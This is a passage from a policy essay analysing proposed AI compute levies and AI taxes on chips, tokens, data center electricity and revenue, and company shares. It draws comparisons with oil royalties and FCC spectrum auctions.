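At that rate, a $30,000 chip would carry a charge of about $5. Customs has reportedly assessed $955 million in duty on H200-class chips, enough to cover 13 years of funding at the level NIST requested. A 25% charge is therefore hard to defend as a way to fund oversight, unless the government plans a vastly larger inspectorate.

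An agency also needs to know that the money will come next year. Chip sales more than doubled in the past year and could fall as fast, so a fixed percentage would produce a surplus in some years and layoffs in others. To keep revenue steady, the rate would have to rise when sales fall and drop when they grow.

| Purpose | Suitable rate | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for risk | The expected harm to others from one more unit | Developers drop projects whose risks outweigh their benefits |
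| Slow development | High enough to stop projects | Less computing, and eventually little revenue |
| Capture rent | Close to 100% of the rent, if officials can isolate it | High revenue with sales unchanged |
| Recover costs | The oversight budget divided by taxed sales | Steady revenue that matches the costs |

Revenue alone can't show whether a levy is working. In a hypothetical $100 billion market where each percentage point of levy removes 1% of the original sales, a 10% levy leaves $90 billion of sales and raises $9 billion, while a 90% levy leaves $10 billion and raises the same amount. Someone who wanted to capture rent would consider the 10% levy a modest success and the 90% levy a failure, but someone who wanted to slow AI would judge them the other way round because the 90% levy removes far more sales.

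The same dispute could arise over the charge on chips for China. It has raised almost no revenue since Nvidia halted shipments, which supporters of tight export controls may welcome.

### The case against taxing an input

The main economic objection to a compute levy rests on the production efficiency result, a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what households buy and earn, but not what businesses buy from one another.

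Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of compounds with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. Without a tax, it chooses computing. A 25% tax raises the price of the computing to $125, so the company switches to the laboratory. The screening now uses $110 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without giving the company a reason to choose the method that uses more resources.

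The general proof is similar. If production is inefficient, the economy could make more of everything from the same labor and materials. The government could pass the extra output to households, for instance by cutting the tax on something everyone buys, and make them all better off. A tax system that leaves production inefficient therefore can't be the best available.

Diamond and Mirrlees had to assume that companies compete and take prices as given, and that the government can set a separate tax rate on every good that households buy and every kind of labor they sell. They also had to assume that companies earn no pure profit or the government taxes all of it away, and that no one's activity harms anyone else or a separate tax already covers the harm.

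Korinek and Lockwood apply the result to compute in an economy where machines do most of the work but people are still the consumers. They would tax the AI services that consumers buy and exempt the computing that businesses use. In a more distant economy, where AI systems own and absorb much of the wealth, they would instead tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate for that tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%.

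Economist Brian Albrecht is harsher in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). He expects computing to become an input to nearly everything, from weather forecasts to fraud detection, so taxing it would make all of these more expensive. He says the cost would compound along the supply chain. That would happen if the government charged at each step, for the chip, the rented hour and then the token. A single charge would shrink as a percentage of the price at each step, because computing is only part of what a finished product costs. Albrecht also cites research against taxing capital, since investors respond by building less, which lowers wages.

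The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* contrasts the levy with a cigarette tax. It argues that governments tax cigarettes because they want people to smoke less, whereas less computing would also mean slower medical research and poorer translation. Like Albrecht, the Reason Foundation repeats the Brookings comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

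The objection is strong against a broad tax meant only to raise revenue. It is weaker against the other purposes, because it assumes that governments tax away all pure profits and that sellers compete, and neither assumption fits this market well. Nvidia's profits are very large, and governments tax away only part of them. When some profits go untaxed, the theorem no longer rules out a tax on inputs as an indirect way to reach them, though it doesn't show that such a tax would be worthwhile. A dominant seller probably already sells fewer chips, at higher prices, than competing firms would, and a charge on sales could reduce the number further. A government that can tax the profits directly should prefer to do so.

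The assumption about harm is less accurate, because no government has a separate tax on the risk of a catastrophe. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that their paper leaves out existential risk and other harms to third parties, so their advice can't settle whether a levy should price risk or slow development. Korinek himself has argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that a government may do well to give up some production efficiency and discourage technology that replaces workers if compensating those workers afterward is costly.

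Albrecht answers that the unpriced effects of compute may be good. Chipmakers learn from one another's experience, and cheap computing lets other industries invent things that chipmakers never get paid for. That would justify a subsidy under Pigou's logic. He doubts that anyone could design it well, and distrusts arguments that let people assert that AI is "wonderful or going to kill us". But most computing may bring unpriced benefits while a few training runs carry a large unpriced risk, and a uniform charge would then be wrong for both.

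The theorem is less relevant to chips sold to China, because it concerns how a country taxes its own production, and the H200 tariff mainly makes computing more expensive for Chinese companies. A country that dominates the supply of a good can gain by charging foreigners more for it, at least until they find another supplier.

### Whether compute tracks risk

A levy that charges for risk has to be based on something that rises and falls with the risk. Chips are a poor match because a hospital can use an H200 to read scans and a laboratory can use the same chip to train a frontier model. A tax collector at the factory gate or the border can't tell how a chip will be used, and the buyer may use it for both purposes in the same week.

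The size of a training run is a better guide, as the gap between $1 billion and 73 cents in the data tax example suggests, but two runs of equal size can carry very different risks. Readers of that proposal objected that AI is unlike car exhaust, where a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the harm of one. The first company to reach a new level of ability may create most of the danger, and a company that builds a similar model a year later may add little. One reader suggested charging only for models close to or beyond the current best. This fits the fear that a new system will escape control, but it fits misuse less well, because each additional company offering a dangerous model gives criminals another place to get it.

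Better algorithms weaken the link further each year. The compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier finding cited in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For models from 2023 to 2025, the paper estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that the high numbers come mainly from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, also finds faster gains than earlier work but describes them as broadly consistent with it.

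Even the slowest of these rates would soon hollow out a fixed charge. Take an invented levy of $1 per billion billion calculations (10¹⁸), and an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations to reach today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Levy today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| 16 times | $100 million | $6.3 million | $391,000 |
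| 60 times | $100 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

If a government tripled the rate every year to keep up with the first row, a hospital whose own software had not improved would pay three times as much each year as the year before for the same harmless work.

A levy might matter little to an efficient developer. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, on hardware that export controls had already restricted. At an assumed $2 an hour, that computing would have cost $5.6 million, and a 25% levy would have added $1.4 million. Epoch AI also finds that some of the most important algorithms help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made large training runs 10 to 50 times more efficient. A levy on the biggest runs could therefore still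 delay the first company to develop a new ability, even if it had little effect on those that followed.

Senior researchers at the leading laboratories are considering other measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would not go out of date as a count of calculations does. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and a tax collector would have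 to get the number from the company that owed the tax.

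## Choosing what to charge: chips, licenses, computing time, tokens or data centers

Most of the Americans who proposed AI taxes in 2026 chose to tax something that companies already count, such as tokens, electricity or revenue, because tax offices can't measure danger. Officials can check these counts against invoices and utility bills. All of these taxes have loopholes, though, because a company can make its own chips, move its computing abroad or change how it counts.

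### Chips

The seller pays a levy on chip sales, or the importer pays it at customs, and officials can calculate the amount from invoices. The 25% tariff on H200-class chips works this way.

A levy on sales misses companies that design chips for their own use. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 that costs $10,000 to make. A 10% tax on the sale would be $3,000. If Google orders a similar chip for its own data center, nobody sells the finished chip, and a 10% tax on what Google pays its suppliers would be about $1,000. The lower tax would give other cloud companies a reason to make more of their own chips. Officials could instead tax Google's chips at their market value, which is easier to estimate now that outsiders can buy them.

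If a levy starts at a certain level of performance, manufacturers can design chips that fall just short of it. Nvidia did this with the H20 to stay within export limits. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes cards that comply with those limits as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, along with renting abroad. Similarly, a version of the H200 with its memory slowed from 4,800 to 4,400 gigabytes per second would fall outside the H200 tariff's range, yet it could still qualify for an export license. A charge that rises in proportion to a chip's speed has no threshold to design around, but it would also apply to gaming cards.

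A levy on exports also creates an incentive to smuggle. The tariff on an H200 declared at $25,000 is $6,250, which a smuggler and a buyer could split by evading it. Smugglers can make much more when chips are banned. Downing puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s, newer Nvidia chips that China cannot legally buy, at $2.8 million in November 2026.

### Licenses

A government can also charge exporters for a license to ship chips, or developers for a license to train a model above a certain size. The fee is easy to collect because officials can withhold the license until the applicant pays.

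But a license is a poor measure of how many chips will be sold under it. With a flat fee per license, Tencent, which has approval for 150,000 chips, would pay the same as a university that wanted ten. A fee per approved chip would have applied to several hundred thousand H200s that Nvidia does not seem to have delivered. The H20 arrangement avoided this problem by tying the payment to actual sales, although Nvidia says it never paid.

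None of the main tax plans in Congress would charge for a training license. If one did, the developer or its cloud provider would have to report the number of calculations in each run, and developers could stop just below the threshold or train in another country. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to decide which models count. The bill would require the Treasury secretary to adjust the number every year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, the threshold would have to drop to about 6 × 10²³ after one year.

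### Computing time

A levy on computing time, charged by the hour or by the calculation, would fall on the companies that rent out chips. These companies already meter their customers' use to bill them. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies also record whether a customer is training a model or running one, so a government could charge different rates for the two.

A levy charged by the hour falls as chips get faster. At 20 cents per chip-hour, a customer who switches to a chip three times as fast finishes the same job in a third of the time and pays a third of the levy. Charging per calculation avoids this problem, but the tax still falls when a model needs fewer calculations to do the same work. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If its developer halves the calculations needed, the tax halves too, even though the model still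 replaces the same amount of human work. That is a problem for a government that wants to replace lost taxes on wages, though one worried about the power grid might welcome the drop in calculations.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, came closest to proposing such a levy. In May 2026, his *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power behind them, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by manipulating either. The bill he introduced in August still measures tokens but replaces computing power with revenue.

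A levy on rentals misses companies that use their own chips, and customers can easily avoid it by renting in another country. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), firms such as Megaspeed International filled Southeast Asian data centers with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Those customers could use chips better than the H200 without anyone paying the American tariff.

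American rules were stricter about buying chips than renting them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023 a seller has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS restated this on May 31, 2026. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies had nonetheless obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Renting from an independent owner did not involve sending any chips to the Chinese company.

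In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close this route by requiring sellers to get a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and by making it harder for data centers anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access. Shortly before, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

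After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further and refused to supply anyone who would rent even part of the capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. ("Neoclouds" are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.) Thousands of B300s came up for sale, many of them first meant for data centers serving Chinese customers, and the price of renting one fell about 7% in a month.

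Chinese companies went abroad mainly to get around a ban, and a 25% charge would give them less reason to move. The fall in rents may have other causes, but the sudden resale of so many chips suggests that much of the region's planned capacity depended on Chinese customers. It also suggests that a government can influence computing abroad if it controls the supply of chips, which the United States largely does and most other countries do not.

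### Tokens

A token tax charges for the use of AI. Mark Cuban, the billionaire investor, proposed one in May 2026. As Digital Today describes it, commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, while open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices would be exempt. Cuban hopes the charge would push companies to use less electricity, and he expects it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At the maximum rate, that implies 20 quadrillion taxable tokens a year:

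$10 billion ÷ $0.50 per million tokens = 20,000 trillion tokens

A fixed charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of a model that sells for 50 cents per million but add only 2% to the price of one that sells for $25.

Each developer also decides how its models split text into tokens, so it could lower its bill by fitting more text into each one. In a reply to Cuban summarized by The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman adds that the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. A job taxed at 50 cents in English could therefore be taxed at up to $7.50 in one of those languages. He also objects that a million tokens would be taxed the same whether they contained spam or valuable legal analysis.

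Some campaign proposals don't specify an exact rate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process. If the unit were a token and the rate a tenth of a cent, the tax on a million tokens would be $1,000, which is 2,000 times Cuban's maximum.

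Charging a percentage of the price avoids most of these difficulties. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the provider's bill. It would apply only to sales to final consumers by providers above a revenue threshold. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it bought, because the paper follows the economists' advice not to tax what businesses buy from one another.

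Under this plan, the cloud companies whose computers run the models would have the main responsibility for enforcing the tax. A cloud company would compare the developer's reported token count with its own logs. If it could not verify the count, it would charge a "norm" rate based on average use for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model's workings and count the tokens themselves.

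Only the last of these methods would work today, and it is the most intrusive. Irwin and colleagues describe the other two as unsolved research problems. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or have the model produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. Some developers also own the cloud, and Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, so it would be checking itself.

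With a percentage tax, however, officials could often use the billed amount instead of counting tokens. They would need to count tokens mainly when a company had no bill to show or when they suspected the bill was false.

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced on August 6 with two other House Democrats, combines the two measures. The rates below come from PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill:

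tax = the larger of 2% × market value of tokens processed, or 3% × AI revenue

Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that he chose the higher of two amounts, one based on AI revenue and the other on the market value of tokens, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by redefining a token. Revenue includes certain dealings with related companies. A company with $100 million in AI revenue would owe $3 million, or more if its tokens had a market value above $150 million, which might happen if it gave AI away to attract customers to another product.

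Both rates rise if unemployment goes above 5% on a measure called U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work. The tax would therefore be heaviest in a recession, whether or not AI had caused it. Casar expects some companies to adopt AI more slowly as a result and calls this "a feature as much as a bug".

Companies can avoid buying tokens if they use their own chips to run open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Cuban would exempt this use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tax inspectors would then have to determine why a company's workforce had shrunk.

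Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax would fall only on American companies and make foreign models more attractive. A tax based on where the customer lives would in principle cover foreign providers too, though collecting it from a company with no American office could be difficult. Smaller countries that adopt such a tax may face retaliation. When European governments taxed digital services by the location of users, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that groups of countries adopt token taxes together.

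### Data center electricity

A tax on electricity falls on whoever runs the data center, including companies that design their own chips. Inspectors can read how much electricity a data center uses from a meter, though they would need to install one wherever a data center generates its own power. Companies can reduce the tax by buying more efficient chips. They pay the same rate whether they use the electricity to store photographs or to train a frontier model.

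In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) calls for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, with larger centers paying more, but does not name a rate. In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports Salinas's estimate that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable electricity.

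The charge per chip is small. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, would use about 13,000 kilowatt-hours if it ran constantly for a year. The charge for that year would be $131, less than half a percent of a $30,000 purchase price. The threshold would matter mostly to small operators, who could stay under it by building two 0.9-megawatt sites instead of one larger site.

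State governments are interested in similar measures. In June 2026, Virginia's Senate finance committee proposed a fee on data centers' diesel generators, tiered by capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The plan kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025.

### Data center revenue

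Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centers on their gross receipts. The committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which he released in August, calls for a "low single-digit" percentage rate on data centers in the United States. The operator would pay, even if another company owned the building. Small corporate IT departments and small local operators would be exempt unless they sold AI services or served the largest cloud companies.

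The plan would also lower the tax on data centers with some older equipment. If a data center has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. The largest companies would not get this reduction. Wyden would also end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year.

When a company uses its own data center for its own AI service, it has no sale to tax, so his staff propose that officials use its costs to estimate its minimum receipts. The estimate would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on the higher of this estimate and its actual receipts.

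Suppose a data center cost $1 billion and officials count a fifth of that each year. They add $60 million of running costs and then a 20% margin:

($200 million + $60 million) × 1.2 = $312 million

A 3% tax would come to $9.4 million, even if the owner reported no sales. The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. This is probably the best answer to self-supply in any of the 2026 proposals, though companies and officials would dispute the margin.

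Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to taxing revenue at all. In Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, the problem is that a company owes the tax whether or not it makes money. The share of profit that the tax takes is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. With a 3% tax and $100 million of revenue, the tax is always $3 million:

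| Profit margin | Profit before the tax | Share of profit taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | 60% |
| 10% | $10 million | 30% |
| 15% | $15 million | 20% |
| 50% | $50 million | 6% |

Michel applies this to a Tax Foundation model of a $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% margin. The 3% tax would take $6.6 million, or 20%, of its $33 million profit. In Charlotte, North Carolina, existing taxes take 24% of profit, so the total would be 44%. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes, mostly on property and electricity, already take 80%, so the new tax would leave the company with no profit.

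These totals are probably too high. Businesses can usually deduct an excise tax from their taxable income, which at the 21% federal rate would lower the cost from $6.6 million to about $5.2 million. An operator might also raise its prices to recover some of the tax. But the pattern in the table still holds, and it conflicts with Wyden's aim of charging the companies most able to pay. The same 3% would take about 4.5% of Nvidia's operating profit at its latest margin, and a far larger share from a small company that rents out Nvidia's chips.

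A tax on American data centers also gives companies a reason to build abroad. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation makes this criticism of Wyden's plan to end tax breaks. Another Cato writer, Scott Lincicome, worries that obstacles at home would send data centers overseas, but he predicts that companies will keep building in the United States without subsidies. Wyden's staff write that foreign data centers serving American customers need "further consideration". They have a more definite plan for data centers in space, which is to have American customers withhold tax from their payments.

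Governments could also tax AI companies' revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" of unemployment from AI, though it would go against his own economic interest.

### Company shares

Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of money. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models, or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving its existing owners' stake.

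A tax paid in shares avoids Michel's objection to revenue taxes, because half the shares in a company that expects little profit are not worth much. Self-supply also matters less, since the share price should reflect the value of chips a company makes for itself. The tax could still discourage investment, because whenever a company later issued shares to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number free.

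The bill would cover more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic; Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also names Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, diversified companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, and the government would take half of the AI business only. It is hard to see where Google would divide its business, now that AI is part of its search engine. The bill would also treat some foreign companies as American, to stop owners from avoiding it by moving the headquarters abroad.

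A fund would hold the shares and make available 5% of its average market value each year, or $25 billion if that value were $500 billion. But the bill does not allow payments that would require selling shares, and many young companies pay no dividends, so the fund might hold valuable shares but have little cash to distribute.

### Where the money would go

Most of the 2026 proposals are responses to the fear of losing jobs, and their spending plans follow from that:

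| Proposal | Use of the money |
|---|---|
| Wyden, data center revenue | Not settled; he would give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects |
| Warren, data center energy | Health care, education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance |
| Salinas, data center electricity | Public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Cuban, tokens | Federal debt or help for workers |
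| Casar, tokens or AI revenue | Grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, health and construction |
| Irwin and colleagues, tokens | General government revenue, including in countries that import their AI |
| Sanders, company shares | Direct payments to Americans, health care, education and housing |

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, would fund an "AI Dividend" for Americans from a tax on AI use and from shares in AI companies, according to Blockchain.News' *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans*. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes collecting a token tax immediately and deciding the details later. He would keep the proceeds in a protected fund for displaced workers, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs.

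None of these plans reserves money for testing AI models, investigating accidents or researching AI safety. Casar's bill would authorize $20 million a year for government AI research, but only on how AI affects work. Salinas's tax alone would raise 24 times the $73 million that NIST requested for 2027. Wyden asked the public how to spend the revenue from his tax, so his plan could still include oversight.

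Sanders's bill addresses safety through control of the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and send representatives to the companies' boards. These representatives would have to promote public safety, along with workers' welfare, competition, the environment and financial solvency, and could put these goals ahead of profit without being sued. The bill reserves one commission seat for someone with experience in AI and another for a representative of public safety or national security.

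## Setting the rate: fixed fees, royalties and auctions

President Trump and Jensen Huang negotiated the 25% charge on chips for China. Governments that charge for drilling rights or radio frequencies use more systematic methods. They set a fixed fee, take a percentage of the value, or let bidders set the price at auction.

### Fixed fees

Companies pay $12,850 for each application to drill for oil on US federal land in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revenues and Disbursements from Oil and Natural Gas Leases* (2026). The fee is the same whether the well produces for decades or turns out dry.

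If the same sum had been charged for an export license, Tencent would have paid 9 cents for each of its approved chips. A fixed fee is reasonable if officials take about as long to check a small application as a large one and the government only wants to recover its costs. But it captures almost none of the value of a large license.

Fixed sums also go out of date. Oil companies must post a bond against the cost of cleaning up their wells, and the minimum stayed at $10,000 per lease from the mid-20th century until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000. Chips change much faster than wells. A charge of $1,000 per chip is 3.3% of the price of a $30,000 chip, but if the manufacturer puts two processors in one package and sells it as a single chip for $60,000, the charge falls to 1.7%.

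Fixed charges can still discourage delay. Oil companies pay rent on federal land until they start producing, at $3 an acre for the first two years, $5 for the next six and $15 after that. The rising rent makes it expensive to hold land for speculation. A similar rent on unused export licenses would discourage hoarding, although it would have done little about the undelivered H200s, because Beijing was keeping them out.

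### Royalties

Once a federal well produces oil, the company owes a royalty on the oil's value. For onshore leases the legal minimum was 12.5% until August 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act raised the rate to 16⅔%. Congress restored the 12.5% minimum in July 2025. Royalties made up $7.19 billion of the $7.52 billion that the government collected from onshore oil and gas in fiscal 2025.

Royalty revenue changes with the market without any new decision. Federal onshore royalties rose from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2020 to $8.1 billion in fiscal 2022, almost entirely before the higher rate could have had any effect. A new royalty rate usually applies only to future leases, which can take nearly ten years to reach production, whereas a new rate on chip sales would bring in money within weeks.

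The right percentage is less clear. Resources for the Future's *New Cuts to Oil and Gas Royalty Rates in Budget Reconciliation* judged that federal rates before the 2025 cut were in line with or slightly below market rates. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *By the Numbers*, a tally by a campaign group, projects a $1.0 billion loss from the lower rate on leases sold since July 4, 2025. Some of those leases might not have sold at the higher rate, but the Congressional Research Service cites studies that expected a higher royalty to have little effect on production.

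The wells most at risk are the ones that barely make money, because a royalty ignores costs. Norway has phased out its oil royalties and taxes profits instead, at a combined rate of 78%. Companies can deduct their investment immediately from the special petroleum tax that makes up most of that rate, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The table compares the two approaches for a barrel that sells for $70, ignoring other taxes:

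| Cost of the barrel | Profit before any charge | Left after a 12.5% royalty | Left after a 16⅔% royalty | Left after Norway's 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $41.25 | $38.33 | $11.00 |
| $60 | $10 | $1.25 | −$1.67 | $2.20 |

Norway takes far more from the barrel that is cheap to produce, yet the company still has a reason to produce the expensive one. Under the American royalty of 16⅔%, the company would not produce the expensive barrel.

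The Norwegian method requires officials to know what the oil cost to produce. This is manageable for an offshore field, which has its own platform and accounts. But Nvidia spreads its research spending over every chip it sells, and nobody can say objectively how much of it belongs to H200s sold in China. The company would have an incentive to assign as much as possible to the taxed sales.

A royalty avoids arguments about cost but not about value. Large oil companies often sell crude to their own refineries, so there may be no market price to check. In the 1990s the US government and whistleblowers accused companies of paying royalties on "posted prices" that the companies had set below the market. More than a dozen companies paid over $400 million in total to settle, and in 2000 the government began to value such oil mainly by published market prices. In Norway, a public board sets a "norm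 price" for crude, and companies pay tax on that price regardless of what they invoiced.

Chip sellers could use similar methods. Nvidia, for example, could lower the price of a taxed chip and charge more for the networking equipment, software and support it also sells. Google's chips for its own data centers are never sold, like the gas that oil companies burn off at the well. The 2022 law charged royalties on most of that gas, and the 2025 law exempted it again.

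### How auctions replaced hearings and lotteries

To set a fee or a royalty, officials have to guess what a permission is worth. For most of the 20th century, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, gave licenses away without trying to price them. It held hearings to decide which of the rival applicants would best serve the public. The hearings were slow and expensive, and officials often had no good way to choose between applicants of equal merit.

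Congress switched to lotteries in 1982. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, reports that the prospect of a free cellular license drew nearly 400,000 applications. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars by luck alone, and mobile networks remained divided among many small owners for years.

In 1993 Congress let the FCC hold auctions but barred it from considering revenue when deciding what each band was for. The first auction, which began on July 25, 1994, sold ten paging licenses for $617 million and drew more than $100 million in bids in the opening round alone. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, reports that receipts from the early auctions far exceeded the predictions of that office and nearly all other forecasters. The main argument for an auction is that the bids reveal what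 the licenses are worth. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) points out that officials would need to know this to set fees that raise as much.

### How the bidding works

Selling the FCC's licenses one at a time would have been risky for telephone companies, which want licenses that fit together. If two neighboring licenses are worth $1 million each to a company separately but $3 million together, the company might pay $2 million for the first and then lose the second to a higher bidder.

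Economists therefore designed an auction that sells all the licenses at once, over many rounds:

1. Each bidder makes a deposit, which limits how many licenses it can bid on at a time.
2. In every round, bidders can make offers on any of the licenses, up to that limit.
3. The FCC announces the highest bid on each license and sets a minimum for the next round that is a certain percentage higher.
4. A bidder who finds one license too expensive can switch to another.
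5. The auction ends, for all licenses together, when nobody makes a new bid on any of them.

Bidders prefer to wait and see what others offer, but if they all waited, nobody would bid. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson solved this with an activity rule. In the early FCC auctions, a company that wanted 12 licenses had to hold the highest bid or make a new one on about four of them at first, on eight in the middle phase and on all 12 at the end. A company that bid on fewer lost the right to bid on the rest later. The FCC's *Duration of Bidding* explains that the agency also hides who made each bid until the auction ends, to deter collusion.

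Milgrom also worked out how big the steps between bids should be. With steps of 10%, the wrong bidder wins only if the two highest valuations are within about 10% of each other, which happens perhaps one time in ten. The loss in that case is at most 10% of the value, so the average loss is about 1% or less:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The largest sale so far covered the C-band, frequencies well suited to 5G mobile service. Between December 2020 and February 2021, 21 bidders won 5,684 licenses for a total of $81.1 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction 107*. Verizon and AT&T spent 85% of that, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Winning Bidders in C-band Auction*. A sale in June 2026 raised $3.6 billion from seven winning bidders.

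### Bidders who could not pay

Congress wanted small companies to get licenses too, so the FCC reserved one large auction, the C block, for them. It let the winners pay 90% of their bids in installments over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. The auction ended in May 1996 with bids of about $10.2 billion. After discounts, this came to $1.35 per megahertz of bandwidth for each person covered. Larger companies had recently paid $0.51 for similar licenses.

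Cheap credit explains part of the difference, since a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. The installments also let bidders gamble. Suppose that a license has an even chance of being worth $6 billion or $1 billion. A bidder who has to pay in full can offer at most the average, $3.5 billion. A bidder who puts down 10% and can walk away from the rest can offer $5.45 billion and still expect to break even:

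0.5 × ($6 billion − $5.45 billion) − 0.5 × $0.545 billion ≈ 0

NextWave Personal Communications won 63 of the licenses with bids of $4.74 billion. It later argued that their value had fallen below $1 billion by the time it received them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998, after paying only about $500 million.

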